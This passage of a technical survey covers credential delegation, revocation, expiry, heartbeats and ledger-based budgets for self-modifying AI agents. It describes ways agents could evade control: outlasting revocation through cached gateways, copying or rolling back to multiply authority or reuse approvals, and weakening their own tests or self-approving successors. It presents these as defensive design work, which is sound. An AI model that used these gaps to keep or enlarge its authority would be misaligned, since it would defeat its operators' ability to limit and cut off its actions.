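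Stricter designs leave all issuing of credentials to an outside authority. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a position paper without an implementation, proposes a credential broker that runs under a separate administrative identity and grants short-lived, narrow permissions. The agent may request more permissions but cannot change the policy that decides whether it gets them. Zhu and Wang place the register of agent versions, the record of their permissions and the final check on each action outside the agents. In their protocol, a copy gets a new identity but no new authority, so copies have to share one budget. OAuth also relies on the authorization server to narrow a credential's permissions. *AIP* describes this as a shortcoming, but it is an advantage for a company that wants a record of every credential.

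Letting an agent issue credentials to its helpers is faster than having an outside issuer do it, and it still works when the issuer is unreachable. It can also improve security, because an agent that cannot quickly get a limited credential for its helper may hand over its own key, which lets the helper do everything the agent can. Having the outside issuer create every credential provides a complete record and a single place to apply total limits, but no new helper can start work during an outage at the issuer.

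### Why a narrower credential can still be untracked

Suppose the agent may delegate once. Without a network connection, it generates a key pair for the freight helper and signs a credential for 20 units a day. In *AIP*, a short-lived helper's public key can serve as its identifier, so the payment service doesn't have to look it up. The service accepts the helper's first order, although the company's issuer has no record of the key. Like K2, this key is untracked, but it has a smaller allowance.

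Attenuation limits what each such key can do but not how many there are. A delegation depth of 1 stops helpers from creating more helpers, but the agent itself can still create a thousand. With macaroons, a helper doesn't need a new key, so the company would have to track the tokens themselves.

Zhou's fourth check, as written, looks up only the certificate presented. Unless that lookup covers the whole chain, the helper could keep making payments after the company had revoked the agent's certificate, as K1 and K2 could when the company revoked only K0. Zhu and Wang describe a related case, where a descendant is offline during the revocation and later presents a stored permission. Their protocol rejects the permission because it checks the descendant's complete ancestry against current records before each action.

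As with other untracked keys, the payment service could refuse any narrower credential missing from the outside register. An automatic rule could register any credential within the agent's own limits without involving a person. The agent could no longer delegate offline, but this matters little for payments because the payment service has to be online anyway. For less serious actions, such as reading a price list, a company might reasonably accept untracked helpers in return for speed.

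### New skills and old permissions

An agent may also become more capable without any new credential or tool. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) sets the rule that learning a skill must not enlarge the agent's authority. The person or organisation responsible declares a ceiling on that authority, and a control system outside the agent decides how much of it the agent may currently use, based on policy, operating conditions and current evidence about the agent. Better evidence can widen the agent's authority up to the ceiling, but raising the ceiling takes a separate decision by whoever is entitled to make it.

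Shajari distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. In one example, a trading agent keeps the same model but changes its memory and task routing and learns a new way to execute orders. An evaluation of version 17 is still a valid record of how that version behaved, but it may no longer support letting version 18 trade with real money. The control system could let the new version continue analysis and simulations, require human approval for live orders, and restore the old limits after a fresh evaluation.

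If the purchasing agent taught itself to issue refunds, the payment service would refuse them, because the ceiling covers only payments to suppliers and anything not listed is forbidden. If it instead learned a faster way to match invoices with orders, it would be using a permission it already had, and the company would have to decide whether its earlier tests still covered the agent. Zhou's scheme would not respond to this change unless it altered a listed tool. Shajari's scheme can respond to changes in memory and learned skills, and can reduce a limit instead of withdrawing access.

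Every change in the agent's authority also gets a new number, which Shajari calls an epoch. Suppose an order is approved in epoch 41, but while it waits in a queue, the agent's limit falls and epoch 42 begins. The program that submits the order must reject the old approval and request a new decision.

Shajari, an independent researcher, tested a prototype with a simulated broker. When market conditions moved outside those covered by the evidence, the prototype cut the maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew the agent's permission to trade live. It restored both when conditions returned to normal. The prototype also reduced the agent's authority after a change of model and blocked an order from an earlier epoch before it reached the broker. Shajari did not test an agent that learns while running, or one that tries to gain authority through a new skill.

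The graduated response also requires a map, drawn up in advance, of which evidence depends on which parts of the agent. If nobody monitors the purchasing agent's memory, or the map doesn't connect memory to the payment limit, the limit will stay the same when the agent learns a new habit. The agent still couldn't exceed the ceiling, but it could use its full 100 units a day in a way nobody had evaluated.

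## Expiry, renewal and revocation

The purchasing agent's example credential expires an hour after issue. If the company stops trusting the agent ten minutes into that hour, it can revoke the credential, or it can refuse the next renewal and wait out the remaining 50 minutes. Revocation is faster, but it works only if the payment service receives the notice and acts on it. Expiry needs no message, because the credential contains the expiry time and the payment service can check it against its own clock.

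### Revocation lists and status checks

Issuers of web certificates have announced revocations in two ways. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file with the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Verifiers download it from time to time, so a certificate revoked just after a download can still be accepted until the next download. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) instead lets a verifier check a single certificate while connecting. The issuer's server returns a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

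An online check gives more current information, but it makes every connection depend on a third party. A page that loads content from many domains can trigger dozens of queries. This led to slow pages, timeouts and abandoned checks, according to *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a rule change by the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers set standards for web certificates. Browsers that got no answer generally accepted the certificate anyway, because refusing it would have made websites unreachable whenever an issuer's server failed. An attacker able to impersonate a website could often block the status query too, and the browser would then generally accept a revoked certificate.

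Each query also revealed to the issuer which website someone at a given IP address was visiting. In *Intent to End OCSP Service*, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer of free certificates, gave this as its main reason for abandoning the protocol. At their peak, its servers handled about 340 billion queries a month, according to its *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025). By 2025 the CA/Browser Forum had made OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory, according to heise online's *Schedule published*.

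A revocation list protects only against certificates that someone has added to it. Issuers must revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, but the CA/Browser Forum concedes that they don't consistently do so, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected.

The purchasing company would avoid some of these problems because it has few verifiers and no reason to hide from its own issuer which services its agent uses. It could send each verifier a new list every minute and have the verifier refuse all requests when its list is more than a few minutes old.

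### Shorter lifetimes on the web

Web certificates are coming to rely on expiry as a more dependable control than revocation. The main argument in the ballot for this change is that a certificate describes the facts when it is issued and becomes less reliable over time. Twenty-five issuers voted for the ballot, none voted against and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported it.

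The maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and is scheduled to fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). A July proposal from the CA/Browser Forum (2026) confirms that the 200-day stage has begun. By 2029, issuers will also have to recheck that an applicant controls a domain if the last check is more than ten days old.

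Most of Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days, but any customer can choose six-day ones, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The six-day certificates contain no address for a revocation list or status service. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, explains that revocation has been unreliable and quick expiry makes it less necessary. Anyone who steals such a certificate's private key may therefore be able to use it for up to six days.

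A six-day certificate lifetime would be far too long for an agent that can make several payments an hour. But the web rules cover only publicly trusted website certificates, so a company's internal issuer can choose lifetimes of hours or minutes.

### How long a credential works after a refusal

After an issuer decides to stop renewing a credential with lifetime T, the agent can keep using its last credential for at most T, plus any amount by which the verifier's clock runs slow. If the agent renews only at expiry and the decision comes at a random time, the credential works for another T/2 on average.

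Agents normally renew before their credentials expire, so that a brief fault doesn't stop them. An agent that renews halfway through a credential's lifetime, T, has between T/2 and T left, or 3T/4 on average. For a one-hour credential, that average is 45 minutes, compared with 30 if the agent renews at expiry. Renewing earlier increases the issuer's load, since N agents renewing at the halfway point send N/(T/2) requests a second, with T in seconds. The table applies this to 10,000 agents, each making ten calls a second.

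| Lifetime | Longest use after refusal | Average use after refusal | Renewals per second, all agents | Most calls one agent can make after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours | 0.23 | 864,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 5.6 | 36,000 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes 45 seconds | 67 | 3,000 |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 22.5 seconds | 667 | 300 |

Ordinary servers can easily issue 67 certificates a second, so five-minute lifetimes are practical even for a large fleet. But the limits in the table hold only if the verifier checks the expiry time on every request. Many services check a certificate only when a connection opens, then leave the connection open for hours. An agent can also extend its access by exchanging its certificate for a 15-minute token just before the certificate expires, which gives it another 15 minutes.

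The last column is the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) argues that this product matters more than the lifetime alone, because designers of sessions for human users could assume about one request a second. He simulated an agent that updates customer records, making 100 calls per time step with a credential that lasts 60 steps. When the issuer revoked the credential at the start, the agent still made 6,000 unauthorised calls. When the agent had to return to the issuer after 50 calls, it made 50 unauthorised calls.

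A limit on uses adds little overhead. The agent contacts the issuer for 2% of its calls if the credential allows 50, and for 10% if it allows ten. But in a second simulation with slower agents, the use limit did no better than a time limit, allowing 32 unauthorised calls against 30. Both results come largely from the assumptions, because the simulator applies the same arithmetic as the formula. The simulated agent also counts its own calls. A self-modifying agent could lose or reset that counter when it rewrites itself, so the verifiers would have to keep a shared count.

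The purchasing agent's spending limit already caps the loss. Whether the agent's credential lasts a minute or an hour, it can spend at most the 100 units allowed per day, or 200 if the hour includes midnight. A short lifetime matters more for actions without such a cap, like deleting files or downloading customer records. But as Parakhin notes, withdrawing a credential does not take back what the agent has already read.

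### Renewal as a decision

Automatic renewal and self-rotation can look the same from outside, because in both the agent gets a new certificate every half hour without anyone's involvement. Under automatic renewal, the issuer's software checks each request against records that the agent cannot change, and it can refuse. Under self-rotation, the agent's current key is enough to get the next one accepted. A one-hour lifetime then cuts off only an agent that doesn't renew in time, and anyone who has copied the key can also keep renewing.

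Web certificate renewals are coming to depend less on earlier checks. Let's Encrypt now reuses a check of domain control for up to 30 days, but its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* announces a limit of seven hours from February 2028. Since Let's Encrypt recommends renewing about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life, nearly every renewal will then need a new check.

The same announcement describes a planned method, DNS-PERSIST-01, in which the domain's owner publishes one lasting record and the issuer checks for it each time. The program that requests renewals then doesn't need permission to edit the domain's records. Similarly, a company can keep the approval for its agent in a register that the issuer reads but the agent cannot edit.

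A register entry that names only the agent's account does not show whether the agent has rewritten itself, so the issuer should check at least the following after a self-modification.

| Question at renewal | Where the answer comes from | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's registration still active? | The company's register | Refuse |
| Has the company approved this version? | The container image's digest, reported by the node agent | Refuse until somebody approves it |
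| Are its tools the approved ones? | The hash that Zhou proposes, computed by a gateway | Refuse, or remove the permissions that depend on the new tool |
| Is this the only running successor of the last approved version? | A version register outside the agents, as in the protocol of Zhu and Wang | Refuse, since it may be an unapproved copy |
| Do the test results apply to this version? | An outside test service | Issue a narrower credential |
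| Are the requested permissions within the ceiling? | The company's policy | Refuse the excess |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a credential broker that makes the last of these checks whenever an agent starts a task. Software can make all six comparisons in a fraction of a second. The purchasing agent renews its one-hour credentials 48 times a day, but a person needs to review a renewal only when the version or tools have changed, which happens several times a week.

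These checks still leave a gap between renewals. If the agent replaces itself at 10:00 and its certificate lasts until 10:50, the new version can use the old version's certificate for 50 minutes. The company can close the gap by having the deployment system report every new version to the issuer, which then revokes the old certificate at once. That brings back the problem of getting a revocation to the verifiers.

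### Received but not enforced

An agent's requests often pass through gateways that cache the agent's permissions to avoid checking with the issuer each time. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages.

- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the sending system queues a signed message about it.
- C2: the receiving system acknowledges the message.
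- C3: the receiving system verifies and stores it.
- C4: every gateway starts refusing the agent and returns a receipt.
- C5: no forbidden action takes effect during a stated period afterwards.

Administrators often see only the first few stages. To test whether this matters, Liu, Yu and Zhang set up 16 machines in Amazon's cloud, including eight gateways and two receivers that each forwarded revocations to four gateways. They then blocked only the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored each revocation, so the process appeared complete to the sender. But its four gateways never received the revocations, and 112 of 225 test calls went through and changed files or database records.

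The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. When the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused every call. The 112 calls were exactly those assigned to the four isolated gateways, so the figure shows what happens after such a fault, not how often one occurs.

Another test used a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini and revoked its access just after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused all of them. When the revocation reached only the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, all of which went through, and 145 changes took effect. The agent rarely completed its tasks in either case, but it could alter data without completing them.

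For the purchasing company, "revoked" should therefore mean that every service that accepts the agent's credential has sent a receipt confirming the change. The company should also check the bank's records for new payments after revoking the agent, because receipts may not be enough. In eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation, a rule that waited for all the receipts wrongly classified five of the other seven as complete because it could not detect actions that took effect despite a receipt. Automated alerts can speed up the decision to revoke, but they can be wrong. In *Optional Traps* (2026), one cut off a legitimate agent that had used a planted credential.

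### Withdrawing one delegation

When agents delegate to each other, the company must also work out who should lose access. Suppose the purchasing agent and a warehouse agent have both authorised the freight helper to read shipping records, and the company withdraws only the purchasing agent's delegation. The helper should keep its access through the warehouse agent, but a system that revokes all access below the withdrawn link would cut it off.

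The opposite mistake is also possible. If the helper had passed its permission to an agent at a freight company, a system that sees only the purchasing company's agents would miss the freight company's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that organisations lose unilateral control once their agents work in an environment shared with others.

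*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives a rule that avoids both mistakes. Withdrawing a delegation link should remove exactly those agents that no longer have a route to a trust root through valid links.

The effects of simultaneous withdrawals must be calculated together. If the company withdraws both delegations to the freight helper, calculating each withdrawal separately removes nobody, because each calculation still counts the other delegation. In 39,991 simulated groups of withdrawals, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that should have been removed about 21% of the time.

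The researchers tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. VERA left the affected agent running in all 320 withdrawals where that agent had a second source of permission. Shutting off everything below the link stopped the agent in every one of those cases. A method that could see only one organisation's agents failed in all 880 cases where the loss of permission crossed an organisational boundary. The researchers designed the workflows, so these counts don't show how common such cases are in practice.

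In VERA, each delegation and withdrawal carries a signature, and a service can check the result without asking a central authority. The check took about half a second for 2,000 agents, and a service would run it once per withdrawal. VERA assumes that one valid source of permission is enough, so it would not suit a payment that needs two approvals. It also relies on other systems to deliver revocations, so a blocked gateway would still not receive them. If someone has stolen the helper's key, the company should revoke the key itself, regardless of who authorised the helper. To cut off all descendants of a faulty version, the company also needs a record of which versions descended from it.

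### Heartbeats

Permission can also expire when an agent's parent, the agent that started it, stops sending messages. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that work only together with a recent signed message from the parent.

1. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second interval and sends it to its helpers.
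2. When a helper contacts a service, the service sends it a random number. The helper signs the number together with its latest heartbeat.
3. The service checks both signatures, confirms that the helper's credential names this parent, and refuses any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old by its own clock, counted in whole intervals.

If the parent stops, its helpers lose access within 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, plus any clock error. The service needs only the parent's public key and a clock, so this works even when the service cannot reach the issuer. In a test, the last helper lost access after 39.2 seconds.

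Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, also tried the scheme with five helpers running on GPT-4o mini, shutting down their parent while they were working. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the helpers made 175 more calls in the 45 seconds he observed, and the tokens would have worked for most of another hour. With heartbeats set to a shorter limit of 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. He reports a 90-fold improvement from comparing a 40-second limit with one-hour tokens, but that limit is only 7.5 times shorter than the lifetime of a five-minute certificate.

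Lost heartbeats can stop legitimate helpers. In a simulation, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when 10% of heartbeats went missing, and 1.24% when 30% did. Liu, Yu and Zhang compared revocation methods in simulation, and the heartbeat scheme failed their criteria because it produces no receipt and requires too many messages.

For a self-modifying system, the main difficulty is that the parent is an agent. Deochake assumes that an operator can shut the parent down and that secure hardware holds the parent's signing key. Anyone who stole that key could produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the company would have to rely on ordinary revocation. Secure hardware prevents the theft, but the parent could still misuse the key. The parent can also derive its helpers' private keys from its own, so it can create helpers that no issuer has recorded. A company that wants outside control should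 have its issuing service send the heartbeats and the purchasing agent only receive them.

### If the issuer goes down

Short credential lifetimes make every agent depend on the issuer being available. If agents renew halfway through a credential's lifetime T, the first agents stop after an outage of T/2, which is 30 minutes for one-hour credentials and two and a half minutes for five-minute ones. By then all 10,000 agents are due for renewal, so the issuer will receive thousands of requests at once when it recovers unless the agents spread out their retries.

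A company can reduce this risk by running several issuing servers in different places, provided they share an up-to-date register. A backup server using yesterday's copy could renew the credential of an agent that the company cut off this morning. The company can also set shorter credential lifetimes for riskier actions, so that the purchasing agent can read price lists all day but needs a credential less than five minutes old to pay anyone.

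Making credentials last longer, or accepting expired ones for a grace period, helps agents keep working through an outage but gives an agent that has been cut off the same extra time. For this reason, Deochake, who includes a grace period as an option, adds it to the 40-second limit. Refusing requests when the issuer is unreachable blocks legitimate requests too. In the comparison by Liu, Yu and Zhang, checking status at every request and refusing on any error reduced legitimate availability by a fifth when a fifth of the operator's messages were blocked.

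For payments, refusing expired credentials during an outage is probably worth the interruption. If the payment service accepted them, an agent that maintains the company's network settings could keep its access by breaking the connection to the issuer, even by accident. If the service refuses them, the same mistake stops payments, and somebody will notice. People will press to relax the rule after the first serious outage, much as Microsoft stopped rotating its consumer keys after an outage.

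### Agents that run for days

Frequent reissue also seems poorly suited to an agent that works on one task for days. An agent that renews each credential halfway through its lifetime would renew a one-hour credential 144 times in three days and a five-minute one 1,728 times, and any failed renewal could interrupt the task. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 agents would need 480,000 certificates a day with one-hour lifetimes or 5.76 million with five-minute lifetimes, and the company would have to record them all.

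Deochake suggests combining a 24-hour certificate with heartbeats. The agent renews its certificate every 12 hours, and the company can still cut it off within 40 seconds. The heartbeats use little bandwidth, about 16 kilobytes a second for 1,000 agents.

However, a service that only keeps time would continue sending heartbeats after the agent had rewritten itself, and the next full check might be 12 hours away. The service should therefore stop sending them as soon as the deployment system reports a new version, and resume only when the issuer has checked that version and granted it a certificate. This would not affect an agent that never changes during its three-day task, but one that changes several times a day would have to wait for approval each time.

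## Passing on authority when a system is replaced, copied or rolled back

After checking a new version of the purchasing agent, an issuer still has to decide how much of the old version's authority to give it. A rule that a successor may do no more than its predecessor fails when there are two successors, as Zhu and Wang's case of cloned authority showed. If version A may spend 100 units and its successors B and C each request a limit of 100, the issuer approves both requests under the rule. B and C can then spend 200 units between them, or 300 together with A if nobody has shut A down.

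The issuer has to add up the permissions that all the running versions hold. Checking each version more strictly would not help, because C's request looks the same whether or not B exists. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) lists as an open research problem how to keep a similar total for each holder of authority across all its tasks. Without such a total, someone could combine many small permissions into an unlimited one.

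Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe the check on a single changing agent in more detail. In their scheme, a grant sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do and lists the kinds of change the agent can make without losing the grant. If the agent makes any other change, such as moving to another model provider, it loses the grant, even for small actions, until somebody renews it. Zhang and Zhang prove that no change can take the agent past the ceiling, as long as a monitor outside the agent checks every protected action. But the scheme follows one agent at a time, so B and C could both pass.

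Coding agents already on the market multiply authority in this way. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode against a list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project. It scored each participant from 0 to 1, counting an outcome fully if the participant could bring it about alone and half if it needed one other participant. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main assistant and every agent it started scored 0.764. OpenCode's helpers and Gemini CLI's general helper also matched their main assistants. Gemini CLI's investigator helper scored 0.115 against the main assistant's 0.527, so a product can give a helper less authority. The scores measure which actions a helper can take but not how often, and none involves a shared budget.

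Nothing about a copy determines whether it should get its own allowance. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney (2026) simulated 16 planning programs and 16 exact copies working through 64 tasks under three sets of rules. Under one, a copy was a new supplier with its own account. Under another, it was extra capacity that its owner licensed out. Under the third, it was a successor that took on the original's duties but not its balance. The programs did the same work in all three runs, and only the ownership, duties and payments differed. Zhu and Wang choose a fourth rule, under which the successors share what remains of the original's allowance.

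### Why a hash cannot identify a version

To divide what is left, the issuer has to say which version holds which share. A hash of the program is not enough to identify the holder. Two identical copies have the same hash, so a record kept by hash could not give them separate shares. And if the company restores last month's code, the old hash returns with it, so last month's approvals and unspent budget would appear to apply again.

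Zhu and Wang therefore assign authority to a generation, which is one particular launch of one particular version. Three things distinguish it:

- its content, meaning a hash of a fixed list of its parts;
- its parent, the single earlier generation from which it received its authority;
- a fresh number, which an outside ledger issues once and never reuses.

The ledger is a record of generations, allowances and spending that no generation can rewrite. It hashes these three together with the outside grant and the complete list of ancestors to produce the generation's identifier. Two copies launched from the same files get different numbers and therefore different identifiers. A restored version also gets a different number and identifier from the original, even if every byte matches.

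In the prototype, the content has eight fields, which cover the agent's code, its skills and software dependencies, the route to its model, its memory policy, the settings that enforce its limits, the program that translates policies into rules, the path through which its actions are controlled, and the name of whoever proposed it. The ledger does not register a generation if any field is missing.

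The memory field covers the memory policy, not the stored memories, so the purchasing agent can learn a new habit without becoming a new generation, as it could under Zhou's certificates. The prototype also has no field for the system prompt. A company could add one, and probably should if its agent edits its own prompt.

### The sum that must not grow

The company's grant sets a total, T, for the agent and all its descendants. Zhu and Wang require the following to hold after every step:

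S + R1 + R2 + … + Rn ≤ T

S is the total spent under this grant by all generations, including those that no longer run. R1 to Rn are the amounts the active generations may still spend. Spending 10 units moves 10 from one of the R terms into S, so the sum of S and the R terms stays the same. Replacing or copying a generation may rearrange the R terms but cannot increase their sum, and nothing reduces S.

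Suppose the company grants 100 units to the first generation of its purchasing agent, V1.

| Event | Spent | Left to active generations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 starts | 0 | V1: 100 | 100 |
| V1 pays 25 | 25 | V1: 75 | 100 |
| V2 replaces V1 | 25 | V2: 75 | 100 |
| V2 pays 15 | 40 | V2: 60 | 100 |
| V2 forks into V3 and V4 | 40 | V3: 35, V4: 25 | 100 |
| V3 pays 10 | 50 | V3: 25, V4: 25 | 100 |
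| V5 replaces V4, using V1's old code | 50 | V3: 25, V5: 25 | 100 |
| The company cuts off V3 | 50 | V5: 25 | 75 |

The rule from the start of this section would have allowed V3 and V4 60 units each at the fork, since V2 had 60. The ledger treats the two children's allocations as one request and rejects it because the total would be 40 + 60 + 60 = 160.

An allowance covers more than money. The ledger also records which kinds of action each generation may take and, in the general theory, how many generations may hold the same permission at once. Without that limit, two siblings could both hold the right to delete supplier records, and a list of the permissions in use would not show the duplication. A separate ceiling limits what all active generations may hold in total, and it still applies when the company issues a new grant.

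### Replacement in one step

Ordinary deployment scripts start the new version, check that it works and then stop the old one, so both can pay while both are running. Stopping the old version first avoids the overlap, but if the new one fails to start, neither version can pay.

In the protocol, a replacement goes through four stages.

1. The ledger registers the new generation as proposed. It may run in a sandbox, but it has no authority.
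2. An independent approver records an approval for exactly this generation.
3. The ledger reserves the new generation's allowance, which may not exceed what the old one has left.
4. In a single transaction, the ledger deactivates the old generation and activates the new one.

A database can guarantee that the last step happens completely or not at all. Each payment request then comes either before that step, when only the old generation can pay, or after it, when only the new one can. An old-generation process may keep running after the step, but the ledger will reject its requests.

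The reservation prevents the old generation from spending money that the new one is about to receive. In the prototype, the old generation cannot take any new protected action while a reservation is open. The prototype has no timer to release abandoned reservations, so a stalled upgrade could stop payments until somebody intervened.

### Dividing authority in a fork

A fork ends one generation and starts two or more, even if the original process continues unchanged. When the purchasing agent starts a second instance to clear a backlog, the first instance also becomes a new generation, with a smaller allowance. This makes copying less convenient, but it prevents any generation from keeping an allowance that the ledger has already reassigned.

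If the agent copies itself without recording the copy in the ledger, both instances present themselves as the same generation and draw on the same allowance, so together they can spend no more than a single instance could.

The prototype is stricter than the theory because it never lets two active generations hold the same permission. V3 and V4 could not both have a general right to pay suppliers, so the company would have to define separate permissions, such as one for paying freight companies and another for paying parts suppliers. Separate permissions may be good practice for two agents with different jobs, but they do not suit ten identical copies sharing a queue of invoices.

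*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system for running agents built at Amazon, lends authority instead and keeps the parent running. Each agent has a budget of model calls and lends part of it to any child it starts. The system refuses a loan larger than the parent has left, and the loan returns to the parent when the child retires. Machine-checked proofs show that a child's permissions never exceed its parent's when it starts, and that the agents in a tree together can't exceed the first agent's budget. The budget proof covers a single batch of loans, so later loans and repayments would need another proof.

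L3M divides budgets but not permissions. An agent that may push code to a repository can start ten children that may all do the same. L3M therefore does not solve the copying problem for actions without a budget. Lending still suits short-lived helpers better than forking does, since the purchasing agent would not have to become a new generation every time it needed an assistant for a few minutes.

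### Cutting off a whole line

Replacing a generation deactivates it but does not affect its descendants. V2 lost its authority when V3 and V4 took over, but that is no reason to distrust V3 or V4. If the company discovers that V2 installed a malicious package, it needs a stronger measure, which Zhu and Wang call an ancestor cut.

The ledger keeps a permanent list of cut generations, and every generation's record includes all its ancestors. Before each protected action, the ledger checks the generation's record against the list. After a cut at V2, the next payment request from V3, V4 or V5 fails because V2 is an ancestor of all three. Nobody has to find the running processes or send them a message. The check works no matter how many generations separate a descendant from V2.

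VERA, the revocation method that Liu, Yu and Jiang designed for delegated permissions, lets an agent keep running if it has a second valid source of permission. A generation in Zhu and Wang's protocol has only one parent, so it never has a second source. This makes it easier to calculate which generations lose authority, but the result is less precise. Even if V5 turned out to be harmless, it would lose its authority and need a new grant.

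The company can provide one through what Zhu and Wang call an independent re-root. All active generations must stop first. An authority that the agent does not control then issues a new grant, and the ledger registers a new first generation, V6, with no parent. V6 may have the same code as V5, but its authority comes entirely from the new grant. The old cuts remain on the list. Deleting V5's ancestors from a file would not have the same effect, because V6 needs a grant that the agent cannot produce.

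The 50 units already spent do not count against the new grant. If the new grant allows 60 units, the line can spend up to 110 across both grants, and only the issuer's judgment limits how often this can happen.

This causes a practical problem for the purchasing agent, which has a limit of 100 units a day. The protocol's budget can only decrease, and every active generation must stop for the new grant needed to refill it. A company could accept a brief pause each midnight. More simply, the payment service could keep the daily total for the whole line, and the ledger could control only which generations may draw on it.

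### Rolling back code without restoring authority

Agent frameworks often let users restore an agent to an earlier checkpoint after a failure. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not restore the outside world to its earlier state. For example, a bank may have already paid a supplier, but the restored agent's memory ends before the payment. Some systems also let users start several agents from one snapshot, all with the same memory of what they are allowed to do.

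In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether restoring an agent to an earlier state could cause duplicate payments. They had an agent, Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B, make transfers through a simulated bank that recognised duplicate payments by their reference numbers. In ten trials, they restored the agent to its state just before the transfer. Each time, the agent made the transfer again with a newly generated reference number, so the bank paid twice. There were no duplicate payments in ten trials without a restore.

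In a second test, the agent used a manager's single-use approval before the restore and had it again afterwards. When the service checked only the signature, it accepted the used approval in both trials, but when it kept its own list of used approvals, it refused every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the outcome follows from how the service works, because a signature stays valid no matter how many times it is used.

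Several copies can also use one approval at the same time. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, studied agent frameworks that pause a task until a person approves it. The approval worked properly when requests to resume came one after another. But when several processes resumed the same paused task together, every one of them carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test settings. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting. The database lets one process proceed and refuses the others, even when they run on different machines.

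Zhu and Wang's rule for rollback builds on the same principle, that the record of what an agent has used must stay outside the agent. Restoring old code creates a new generation whose parent is the current one. The new generation needs a new approval and gets at most what its parent has left. In the example, V5 runs V1's code but has 25 units, not the 100 that V1 started with. If restoring the code also restored its old allowance, V5 could use 100 units on top of the 50 already used.

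The fresh approval matters because Tallam's experiment suggests that V5's memory may make it act differently from V1, the version somebody approved.

Suppose V5 misbehaves and the company rolls back by replacing it with V6, which runs older and safer code. V6 is a descendant of V5, so a later cut at V5 would disable V6 too. If the company makes the cut first, no active generation is left to roll back from. In either case, the company needs a new grant if it wants to cut V5 off permanently and keep the old code running.

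The ledger limits duplicate payments but does not prevent them. If the agent repeats a request exactly, the ledger returns the original receipt and charges nothing. But the agents that Zheng and colleagues restored wrote new reference numbers, and the ledger would treat a request with a new number as a new payment. If V5 had 25 units left and repeated a payment of 10 under a new number, the second payment would go through. Zheng and colleagues propose comparing each request after a restore with a log of earlier ones, using a language model to judge whether two requests mean the same thing. They have not built this, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be manipulated.

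The ledger itself must never be rolled back either. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored the database from a snapshot. If the purchasing company restored its ledger from yesterday's backup, every unit spent since then would become available again. Zhu and Wang assume this cannot happen. In practice, the company would have to compare a restored ledger with the bank's records before letting any generation pay.

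### Who may approve a successor

All these steps depend on an approval that the agent must not be able to supply, even through helpers with other names. Zhu and Wang therefore ask who controls the approver. They call whoever ultimately controls a person or program its control root, which is unrelated to the trust root that verifiers use to check certificates. Before activating a generation, the ledger checks three things.

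- The approver is not the new generation itself.
- The approver's control root differs from that of the proposer, which is normally the version of the agent that wrote the change.
- The approval names this exact generation and its exact content.

If V5 proposes V6 and has three of its own test programs approve it, the outside register of control roots lists those programs under the same root as V5, so the ledger counts none of their approvals. One approval from a test service that the company's security team runs would be enough.

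The check is reliable only if that register is accurate. If the security team's test service loads its tests from a repository that V5 maintains, the register shows two control roots when there is only one. The ledger stores the word "approve" and a hash of the evidence, but does not examine the evidence, so an approval from a careless reviewer also passes the check.

Chen and colleagues' results illustrate the difference between adding a reviewer and adding an independent one. In two of Codex's modes, 279 of the 597 possible outcomes required a second participant, which was the user in one mode and another language model in the other. Both modes got the same score for how many participants must act together, but the score does not account for who controls the reviewing model. If a self-modifying agent could edit that model's instructions, the second participant would add little protection.

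Evidence the agent produces itself still has some use. Under Zhang and Zhang's scheme, an agent with a ceiling of 100 units might start with 20 and earn more by passing tests. If the agent can influence the tests, the company can rely only on the ceiling of 100, because a manipulated agent could weaken the tests and then pass enough of them to reach it. To rely on a lower limit, the company needs something the agent cannot produce, such as an outside attestation, an independently controlled evaluator or a new signature from a person. Under L3M's simpler rule, agents may issue grants to their children but never to themselves.

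### What Zhu and Wang tested

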